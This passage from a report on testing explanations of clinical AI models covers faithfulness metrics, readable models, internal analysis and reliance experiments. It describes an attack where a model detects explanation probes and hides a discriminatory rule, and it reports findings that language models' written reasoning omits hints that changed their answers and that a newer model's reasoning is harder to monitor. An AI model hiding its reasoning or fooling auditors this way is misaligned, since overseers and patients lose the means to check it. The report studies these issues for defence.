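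Delaunay's figures suggest that this also happens in practice. In the triage notes, deleting random words lowered the probability of the model's chosen urgency level by 0.056 on average, while replacing random words with a placeholder lowered it by 0.111. The words were no more important in the second case, so the placeholder itself probably caused the extra drop. As a result, KernelSHAP's advantage over a random ranking shrank from 0.40 to 0.32. Evaluators should therefore always report the random ranking's results alongside the method's, and try more than one way of removing features.

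*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes two conditions in its definition of faithfulness. Agreement means that an explanation's scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and validity means that training prepared the model for such changes. The paper's own language model meets the validity condition for deleted words because it was trained to fill in gaps, with a varying share of the words hidden in each text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which built the model, but their argument doesn't depend on the product.

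Training a model with some values missing makes a deletion test fairer, but the test is still hard to interpret. A model trained this way may estimate a missing lactate value from the other readings. Its output would then barely fall when lactate is deleted, even if it relies heavily on lactate when the value is present.

### Comparing predicted with observed changes

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the list of top features. The infidelity measure, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, also tests the sizes of the scores:

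infidelity = average over *I* of [*φ* · *I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*))]²

Here *I* is a change to the input, *φ* is the list of feature scores, and *φ* · *I* is the sum of each score multiplied by the change in its feature. This sum is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and the expression in round brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

Suppose explanation A gives features 1 and 2 scores of 0.4 and 0.2, while explanation B gives them 0.1 and 0.3. If each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when removed, the predicted fall in the output is the sum of the removed features' scores. Removing feature 1 actually lowers the output by 0.1, and removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.3. B's scores match both falls exactly. A's scores are off by 0.3 and 0.1, so its infidelity, the mean squared error, is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05.

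Suppose that removing both features together lowers the output by 0.7, to 0.2. A predicts a fall of 0.6 and B a fall of only 0.4, so if the evaluator tests only this change, A has the lower infidelity, 0.01 against 0.09. Sarpong and Commey note that the choice of changes determines what the measure tests: small random changes test robustness to noise, while setting features to the baseline tests their removal. They also give a formula for the scores that minimise infidelity for any chosen set of changes. A vendor could use it to tune an explanation to the test, so the evaluator should choose the changes independently.

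Averaging can also hide a serious miss. If an explanation predicts nine changes perfectly and misses the tenth by 0.5, its infidelity is 0.025, about the same as if it had missed all ten by 0.16. For a safety case, it would be better to ask for what Madsen and colleagues call agreement, where every prediction must fall within a stated tolerance.

### Retraining without the top features

The last test tries to avoid strange inputs altogether. Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the features that the explanation ranks highest from the training data and training a new model on what is left, a procedure they called ROAR (remove and retrain). The new model is used to the gaps, so a fall in its accuracy can't come from surprise at the missing values. The evaluator compares it with another model trained after removing the same number of random features:

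extra loss = accuracy without random features − accuracy without the top features

Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but a computationally demanding one, because every point on the curve requires training a new model. That would be a serious obstacle for a large image network but a minor one for a network as small as COMPOSER.

However, a faithful explanation can fail a test that involves retraining the model. Suppose two blood tests, *a* and *b*, always agree, and the model uses only *a*. A faithful explanation then ranks *a* first. When the evaluator removes *a* and retrains, the new model uses *b* instead and is just as accurate, so the explanation fails. The retraining test shows whether a feature contains information that the other features lack, which is useful to know about the data but doesn't establish which features the alarm on the ward is using.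 It also averages over many patients, so it can't show whether the list beside any particular alarm is faithful.

### Choosing between tests that disagree

Evaluators regularly find that measures of faithfulness conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the explanation method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that this doesn't require a strange model. They construct one with four features whose output never falls when a feature is added, and which gives an output of 20 for the input they explain. Removing features 1 to 4 singly lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

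| Feature scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins once, and the explanation with perfect infidelity comes last on both of the other measures.

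Shanklin and colleagues disagree with researchers who have concluded from such conflicts that the measures are too unreliable to use. They argue that the tests mostly measure different things correctly, because an explanation such as "high lactate" is ambiguous. It might mean that the output depends on lactate, that lactate is enough to produce the output, or that lactate contributed a certain amount. All of these are claims about the model's behaviour, and someone has to choose one before anybody can test the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues think this choice should depend on the explanation's form and purpose and the rules that govern it.

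An American lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice stating the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this that groups related features into factors. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and uses Shapley values to split the gap between their two scores among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

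A reference close to the approval threshold makes more sense than a very strong applicant, because applicants want to know why they fell short, and one method in the official guidance compares them with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4 when both are present, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would remove the whole 4. If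 the lender's record of credit use is wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would fix this case. But, like occlusion, it would miss both factors whenever either alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, but say that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking should justify it.

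Their argument applies quite well to the ward. A faulty reading that raises the risk only in combination with another could be left off a list of three factors just when the nurse needs a reason to doubt it. The evaluator therefore has grounds to prefer comprehensiveness for a list meant to help her catch faulty readings. But a vendor could exploit the freedom to choose a test by running all of them and reporting the one on which its method does best. The hospital should settle on the test, and the reason for it, before anyone sees the results.

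### Five rankings of the words in a triage note

Delaunay's audit shows how much the choice matters for a model of roughly the right kind. A program generated short emergency notes, each with one or two real warning signs, some neutral history and, in a third of the notes, an alarming but irrelevant sentence such as one about a worried family. A small language model then judged whether each patient needed immediate care. The table compares four methods and a random ranking:

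| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Top words from the real warning signs | Top words from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.382 | 0.013 | **56%** | **12%** |
| LIME | **0.455** | −0.096 | 52% | 13% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.422 | −0.108 | 49% | 19% |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.445 | **−0.124** | 49% | 18% |
| Random ranking | 0.052 | 0.366 | 34% | 25% |

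All four methods do far better than the random ranking, so their scores reflect something about the model, but no method is best on every measure. LIME is best on comprehensiveness, KernelSHAP on log-odds is best on sufficiency, and occlusion is best at picking out the warning signs. The negative sufficiency scores mean the model was more confident with only the top words than with the whole note, apparently because the filler diluted the evidence.

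The last two columns cover only notes that the model judged correctly, and the final column is further limited to notes that contained an irrelevant sentence. Both columns measure agreement with the notes' author, so they partly measure plausibility. An operator should still know that nearly half of the best method's top words came from outside the warning signs.

A probability is saturated when it is so close to 1 that removing one of two strong signs barely changes it. Saturation distorts both the explanations and the tests. One patient in the audit had been having a seizure for more than five minutes and also had very low blood pressure and cold, clammy skin. The model put the probability of needing immediate care at 0.968. Occlusion gave "seizing" a score of 0.20 but the strongest sign of shock only 0.05. KernelSHAP, which also tests combinations of missing words, ranked "emergency" second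 with 0.22 and "clammy" third with 0.09. The model may well have reacted to "emergency", but the word doesn't help a nurse, because it comes from the sentence saying that the patient has come to the emergency department.

Whether two methods appear to differ also depends on the scale. Across four models, KernelSHAP on log-odds was significantly more comprehensive than ordinary KernelSHAP when Delaunay measured the fall in log-odds (adjusted *p* = 0.004). When he measured the fall in probability, he found no detectable difference (*p* = 0.61). A method that works in log-odds could be expected to do well on a test in log-odds, so the significant result is weaker evidence than it looks. If an alarm fires at a fixed probability, an evaluator would do better to count how often removing the top factors takes the output below that threshold.

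The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the notes are synthetic. The model in the table was right about the need for immediate care only 63 per cent of the time. It could still be explained faithfully, but a hospital would be unlikely to choose it. Larger models assigned 97 to 100 per cent of the notes to the correct urgency level out of three, but Delaunay tested their explanations on only 24 texts per model, half of them triage notes.

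### Explanations made to look innocent

Sarpong and Commey describe an attack, devised by Slack and colleagues, in which the model's builder tries to deceive whoever checks the explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP query the model mostly with altered copies of the input, which look different from real data. The builder exploits this by making a model that detects the altered copies and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real cases.

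A triage model could be built to give patients with poor insurance a lower priority without the explanation showing it. Its output would depend on insurance for real patients, but on lactate whenever a program replaced some of a patient's values to compute the feature scores. The screen would then list lactate as the top factor.

Several of the tests above would miss this. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity also use altered inputs, so the model would behave harmlessly on them and the explanation would appear faithful. The explanation would also pass the parameter randomisation test, because randomising the parameters would change its scores. The evaluator would be more likely to detect the problem by comparing the model's outputs for real patients who differ only in their insurance. Another defence is to generate altered inputs that look real, but this requires a second model,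 which also has to be checked.

An attacker can also leave the model alone and change the input. Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues found changes to images that were almost invisible and hardly affected the prediction but gave a very different heat map. The region-by-region structure of these networks makes this possible: crossing a boundary between two regions barely changes the output, but it can change the gradient abruptly. An enemy might try this against a drone's camera. In a hospital, ordinary noise in a scan is the likelier cause of such jumps. The evaluator can measure them with

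maximum sensitivity = largest change in the feature scores over all inputs within distance *r* of *x*

A low value means that the explanation is stable, though a screen that always said "lactate" would be perfectly stable too.

Vendors can get a reassuring explanation without rigging the model. They can choose among several methods, baselines and list lengths, and pick a combination that never puts an embarrassing feature in the top three. Shanklin and colleagues cite legal and technical work warning that providers can use this freedom to select explanations that are hard to contest. An evaluator who receives only the finished list can't detect this selection, so the hospital needs access to the model or a third party who has that access.

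### What a pass allows an evaluator to tell an operator

If an explanation passes, the evaluator can tell operators something specific about it. The wording should follow the test:

| Test passed | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | "The list depends on what this model learned." |
| Planted shortcut | "When we gave the model an obvious shortcut, the list usually showed it." |
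| Comprehensiveness | "In past alarms, the score usually fell a long way without the readings listed." |
| Sufficiency | "In past alarms, the readings listed were usually enough to give a high score." |
| Infidelity | "For the changes we tried, the list predicted the new score to within the stated error." |
| Retraining | "Across many patients, the readings listed contain information that the others lack." |

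A claim that explanations are "usually" right needs a number. Because of the impossibility theorems in the last section, passing the test can't guarantee that the next explanation will be right. It only supports a claim about how often explanations were right in the cases tested. If the prediction held in 90 of 100 randomly chosen past alarms, the long-run rate could reasonably be from about 83 to 94 per cent. It might be lower for rare conditions or for patients unlike those in the sample.

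None of the sentences in the table means that an alarm is correct, that lactate is making the patient ill, or that treating it will help. A nurse who hears only that the hospital has "validated" the explanations could assume all three. It would be more useful to tell her during training, "If the first reading on the list is wrong, the alarm would probably not have sounded without it", provided that the evaluator has tested exactly that on the hospital's own alarms. The statement applies only to the model version and explanation settings the evaluator tested. If either changes, the evaluator has to withdraw the statement until someone repeats the test.

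## Replacing feature scores with readable models, internal analysis or written reasons

A hospital that finds these tests too much trouble, or their results too weak, could replace feature scores with a model simple enough for people to read, an analysis of what happens inside the network, or a language model's written reasons. Any replacement has to be faithful to the model and readable in the few seconds an operator has. Only readable models come close to meeting both conditions, and mainly when the data already comes as a table of meaningful values.

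### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, designers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. The formula of an interpretable model is its explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model computes. A black box with a separate explanation gives an engineer two models to troubleshoot. If that explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, the user also cannot tell when it is wrong.

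Operators also know things that aren't in the database. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest. The score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. They could see the omission if the formula were readable.

Rudin reproduces a points score for rearrest within three years of release, which an algorithm called RiskSLIM learned from data:

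| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| Number of prior arrests above a further cut-off | 1 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old who gets both points for the number of arrests, but has no arrests for a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, for a risk of 88.1 per cent. With the same record at 45, he would score 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, for a risk of 50 per cent. The risks in the table follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − total)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of rearrest by about 2.7.

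A ward could use a score of the same form. Suppose high lactate counts for 2 points, low blood pressure for 1 and a fast heart rate for 1, and the alarm sounds at 3 or more. A patient with high lactate and a fast heart rate scores 3 and sets it off. If the nurse learns that the blood sample stood for an hour, she can subtract 2 and see that the alarm depended on a doubtful value. She doesn't need a second program to explain the alarm, and nobody has to test whether the explanation is faithful.

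She could probably do that sum within the 8 seconds assumed earlier, although a designer would still have to time it. The sum gets harder as the score includes more items. Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, while COMPAS needs more than 130. Rudin also points out that if staff mistype 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error. The Epic Deterioration Index has 31 measures, too many to work through at the bedside. It is also proprietary, and Rudin counts a secret formula as a black box however simple it is.

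A readable rule can still be medically unsound. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules from tables, warns that the rules may reflect bias, measurement artefacts or how the data were sampled. Nobody should treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field have checked them. The nurse in the example can see that lactate above a certain value adds 2 points, but not whether that value is the right threshold for concern.

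### When a readable model is less accurate

An algorithm that learns a short list of rules or points typically minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × size of the model

where the designer chooses *λ*. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra item has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The designer therefore decides openly how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

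Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences had similar true-positive and false-positive rates to COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models to find and correct faults in the data brought larger gains.

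That last point is important because a benchmark on a fixed dataset can't show it. But both examples come from her own research, and rearrest may be hard to predict with any model, so a tie between models there is weak evidence about predicting sepsis in a hospital.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), deep networks generally do best where data is plentiful, but additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, generally beat deep networks on tabular data. This only partly supports Rudin, who counts boosted trees among the complex models.

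*XNNTab* (2025) compares a new interpretable network with older models. The network beat the readable models on nearly all the datasets and tied with logistic regression on one. It was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on three datasets. The researchers were testing their own method, so they were not neutral, but the results suggest that using ordinary readable models meant losing some accuracy on most of these datasets.

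The largest of these comparisons, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, covers 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The characteristics of a dataset were a fair guide to which method would best predict a quantity, but a poorer guide to which would best sort cases into classes, which is what an alarm does. A hospital therefore has to try several methods on its own data. It should also allow for long training times, because the methods that search for very short models were much slower.

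The small alarm score from earlier shows one way in which accuracy is lost. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so its output for two features is *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). Someone can read it one curve at a time. But *f*(*a*, *b*) = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) doesn't have this form:

| Lactate (*a*) | Blood pressure (*b*) | *f* | Closest additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
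| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |

Raising lactate from 0 to 2 adds 1 to *f* when *b* is 0, but 2 when *b* is 1. An additive model has to add the same amount in both cases, here 1.5. Whatever curves it uses, it will be off by at least 0.25 for at least one of these four patients.

A designer can fix this by adding a surface for each pair of features that act together. Engineers often call the resulting models "glass boxes" because they can plot every surface. But 40 features form 780 pairs, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a single lopsided bell shape. On six benchmarks, this was about as accurate as a standard additive model and close to the accuracy of models with unrestricted pair surfaces. The paper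 also reports how accuracy changes with the number of components a person has to inspect, which is more useful to a hospital than a general claim that the model is interpretable.

*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data as an active field of research, but a hospital only needs to know how the models compare on its own task. Rudin proposes that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If a vendor's network caught two more of every hundred septic patients than a five-item points score, at the same rate of false alarms, the hospital might well choose the network. If the two were equally good, it would be hard to justify paying for the network and then for an explanation of it.

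### Images, waveforms and named concepts

A readable formula explains little if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. A linear model of a 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 weights, one for each pixel. Each weight determines exactly what its pixel adds to the output, but no radiologist could learn anything from a weight of +0.002 on pixel 31,407. The same is true of a formula over thousands of voltage readings from a heart trace.

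Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but she believes designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. For complex domains like this, she suggests models that base their predictions on past cases. She finds heat maps inadequate because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She reproduces two heat maps of the same photograph that look essentially the same, although one marks the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

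Another approach is a concept bottleneck. A network first turns the image into named concepts, such as "fluid in the left lung: 0.8", and a simple formula then combines them into a risk score. The operator can read the formula, but an ordinary network still produces the 0.8. That number may reflect things other than fluid, a problem known as concept leakage. Rudin mentions a network that picked up the word "portable" on X-rays, which described the equipment rather than the patient. If a bottleneck's "fluid" value also reflected that word, its label would be misleading even though the formula added the values correctly.

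In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues reported building this idea into a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. Before it produces each token, it splits its internal state into three parts. One is a weighted sum of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The second is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and the third is whatever is left. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of every possible next token splits exactly:

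token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The split involves no approximation, unlike LIME or a sampled SHAP, but it covers only the final step. The large network that computes how strongly each concept is present remains opaque, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable. To measure the influence of each input word, they still use Integrated Gradients, with the mask from training as the baseline.

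They measure how much of the output goes through concepts with

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

The final model's contribution averages 0.893. This figure includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it does not mean that 89 per cent of the model is explained. If the named part were 1, the unnamed part 7.9 and the remainder 1.1, the contribution would be 0.89 even though only a tenth of the total had a name.

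The concept names are reasonably good. In a test of the concept library, people rated how well labels fitted a concept's characteristic words, giving automatically generated labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and human-written labels 3.50. For the finished model, another language model rated the match between concepts and the words they promote at 3.81 out of 5. One measure got worse in the last stage of training, as the named and unnamed parts overlapped more. These ratings don't measure whether someone could use the concepts to catch a mistake.

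The paper's main claim is that the performance lost to interpretability doesn't have to increase as models grow. Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power, and report that the concept module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount while the measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, against a mean of 57.8 for six similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, against 45.4 for five comparable models. The difference in computing power may account for much of the gap, but these figures don't yet show that a hospital would lose nothing by choosing the interpretable model.

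Each token's score can depend on up to 160 concepts, and an answer contains many tokens. Computing the concepts takes almost no extra time, but an operator could not read them all in 8 seconds, so a designer would again have to choose a few and hide the rest. The numbers would be more trustworthy than those of a post-hoc method, but the nurse would still see a short list of top factors.

### Analysing a network's internal activity

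Most networks in use have no such module, and researchers have to analyse them after training. One obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes the list of numbers *h* that describes the activity in one layer and turns it into a much longer list *a*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original from *a* as closely as it can. In a common version, training minimises

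(difference between *h* and its reconstruction)² + *λ* × sum of the entries in *a*

The second term keeps most entries at zero. The researcher then names an entry by looking at which texts make it large. Researchers call these entries "features", but "components" avoids confusion with the model's inputs. Researchers have found components for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states.

The autoencoder never reconstructs the network's activity perfectly, and the components don't account for the activity it misses. They also describe only the layer the researcher trained the autoencoder on. Their names are based on correlation, so a component named for fever because it is active in texts about fever might have no effect on the output. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different components, and in which random autoencoders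 did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

Circuit tracing follows how components in one layer raise or lower the activity of components in later layers, through to the output, and draws the result as a diagram. An engineer might find that "low blood pressure" and "cold skin" feed a component for shock, which raises the probability of "immediate". Errors in the components carry over into the diagram and can build up. If each link in a chain of five accounted for 90 per cent of the effect it passed on, the whole chain would account for 59 per cent.

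Someone also has to decide which components mattered for a particular output, and researchers may use feature scores for this. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this use of the scores in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an autoencoder that splits one of its layers into 32,768 components. They trained classifiers to predict from the components whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for the classifiers. Then they increased 116 components inside the language model, one at a time, and measured how far each increase moved the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

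| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The average SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (a rank correlation of 0.256, which means that one ranking accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other). Their correlations with direction were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a positive score did not indicate whether the component would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". The plain weights of the linear classifier did much better on direction. SHAP and the two gradient methods in the study agreed far better with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so methods still need to be tested even when they agree.

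Scores for individual sentences carried a slight signal about direction, with correlations of about 0.1, but averaging over many sentences removed it. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. SHAP ranked a changed component above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time when they added a positive or negative clause, but only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, when they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence.

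The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task. It is also limited because the SHAP scores described the classifiers, while the interventions changed the language model. The scores were exact for the linear classifier, so the failure must come from the difference between that classifier and the language model it stood in for. The result shows that someone can have correct scores for a stand-in and still be wrong about the real model, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes what it explains.

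For now, internal analysis requires specialists with access to the network's internals, usually the developer or an outside auditor. They need time to train an autoencoder, name its components and check them by intervention, so the analysis is realistic before a launch or during an investigation, when they have days or weeks. It could help them find out whether an image model has learned to recognise portable X-ray machines. For a network as small as COMPOSER, they would probably learn more by querying the model directly. A nurse can't use this analysis during an alarm, but she may benefit if someone finds and removes a fault beforehand.

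### Reasons that a language model writes for its own output

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This is the most accessible of the alternatives because an operator needs no training to read it. But the text is itself an output of the model, and Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary model training does nothing to ensure that the written reasons reflect the calculation that produces the answer.

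Researchers test this by adding a piece of information that changes the answer and seeing whether the reasons mention it. Suppose a triage model calls a patient "immediate", but changes this to "routine" when the note also contains the sentence "The registrar isn't worried". If its reasons list only a normal temperature and a steady pulse, they have left out what made the difference. The usual measure is

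mention rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasons mention it / all answers changed by the hint

If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the written reasons mention it in 12 of those 40, the rate is 30 per cent. The other 60 cases are excluded because the model might have given the same answer without the hint.

In an early experiment of this kind, which Madsen and colleagues cite, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a set of example questions so that the right answer always came first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer sometimes stayed the same, so in those cases it can't have depended much on the written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues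 repeated the hint test on newer models trained to reason at length, and these still left out most of the hints that had changed their answers.

OpenAI has studied the related question of whether someone who reads a model's reasoning can catch it misbehaving. Its December 2025 study used 13 evaluations and found OpenAI's models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. Reading the reasoning worked substantially better than watching only what the models did, and longer reasoning generally helped.

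The trend since then has been towards less monitorable reasoning. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in the standard tests, where Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did of theirs.

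OpenAI also reports that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the model is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. Astra may therefore behave better while being harder to check. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts also worry about Astra's design, a looped transformer, which can run its calculation through the same layers repeatedly without producing any text. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

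Written reasoning can still be useful evidence when it is incomplete. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers contributed to a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile", and that the company says reading it has helped to reduce misbehaviour. Suppose a model relies on an improper shortcut in 10 per cent of cases. Its reasons mention the shortcut in 40 per cent of those cases, and wrongly suggest it in 2 per cent of the others. A mention is then strong evidence that the model used the shortcut, raising the probability from 10 to 69 per cent. If the reasons don't mention it, the probability falls only to about 6 per cent, which offers little reassurance.

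Written reasons help an engineer, or a monitoring program that can read thousands of transcripts, far more than they help an operator with one case. At four words a second, the nurse could read 32 words in 8 seconds if she did nothing else. She would probably find the reasons convincing whether or not they were true. If the text gave a value and a time, such as a lactate of 4.1 at ten past two, she could at least check that in the record.

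Written reasons also can't fix an alarm that runs on another kind of model. COMPOSER outputs only a number. If a vendor gave COMPOSER's alarms to a language model and asked it to explain them in plain English, the result would be another post-hoc explanation. The language model could describe the patient's readings fluently, but it could only guess why the alarm had sounded unless the vendor also gave it reliable information about COMPOSER's calculation.

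## Testing what non-experts understand and whether they catch errors

A hospital can check an explanation against the model without involving nurses, but it has to run an experiment with them to learn how they will read the explanation and whether it will help them reject a false alarm. The first experiment should have no time limit, because an explanation that doesn't help nurses with unlimited time is unlikely to help them in 8 seconds.

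### Designing a test on people

An experimenter can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. One group studies past cases with the model's outputs, and another studies the same cases with explanations added. Both groups then predict the output for new cases. If the second group does no better, its members learned nothing useful about the model from the explanations, even if they say the explanations were clear. About half of the new cases should be alarms, because if 80 per cent were, someone who always answered "alarm" would score 80 per cent.

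The experimenter can also ask how changing one input would affect the result. For the earlier patient, with feature scores of 1.8 for lactate and 0.8 for blood pressure, the experimenter could ask whether the alarm would still sound if the lactate term fell by 0.7, then ask the same about the blood-pressure term. Either change would stop the alarm, but a nurse who has seen the scores may well expect only the change in lactate to do so. Her answers would reveal the mistake, whereas she could sincerely answer yes to "Did you understand the explanation?"

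Someone can understand a model fairly well and still follow it when it is wrong, so catching errors needs its own test. Some of the advice has to be wrong, and a comparison group has to see the same advice without an explanation. Otherwise the experimenter can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. The two basic measures are

overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

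underreliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose nurses judge 100 cases, each with two possible answers. They decide alone, see the advice, and decide again. These invented results compare advice alone with the same advice plus a list of top factors:

| First decision | Advice | Cases | Right at the end, advice alone | Right at the end, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
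| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 78 |

With advice alone, underreliance is 8/80 (10 per cent) and overreliance is 14/20 (70 per cent). With the list, underreliance falls to 5 per cent and overreliance rises to 90 per cent. The list made the nurses more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, but someone who measured only accuracy would miss this, because accuracy is 78 per cent both times.

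The two effects cancel out here because of how often the advice is right:

change in accuracy = share of right advice × fall in underreliance − share of wrong advice × rise in overreliance

This gives 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 percentage points. If the advice were right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy by 7.5 points. A trial that uses unusually good advice can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful.

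The overreliance figure also includes cases where the advice did no harm. In 10 of the 14 cases where nurses without the list followed wrong advice, they had already made the same mistake on their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used newer measures that count only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. The list raises relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first decisions that people correct after seeing right advice, from 12/20 to 16/20. It lowers relative self-reliance, the share of right first decisions that people keep after seeing wrong advice, from 6/10 to 2/10.

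Both newer measures require a first decision, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. A nurse who opens a chart and finds an alarm hasn't made a first decision, so her behaviour may differ. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work.

Small trials can't measure these rates well. Suppose an explanation lowers overreliance from 40 to 30 per cent. A trial needs about 350 judgements of wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each nurse judges 20 cases, four of them with wrong advice, the trial needs nearly 90 nurses per group, and more if some nurses are consistently more trusting than others. Few of the clinical experiments below are close to that size.

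### How people read feature scores

People tend to overestimate how much feature scores have taught them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave SHAP explanations of single predictions to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. The participants had to infer the model's general behavior from these explanations, and they rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. An operator who sees one alarm after another has to make the same inference without being tested on it.

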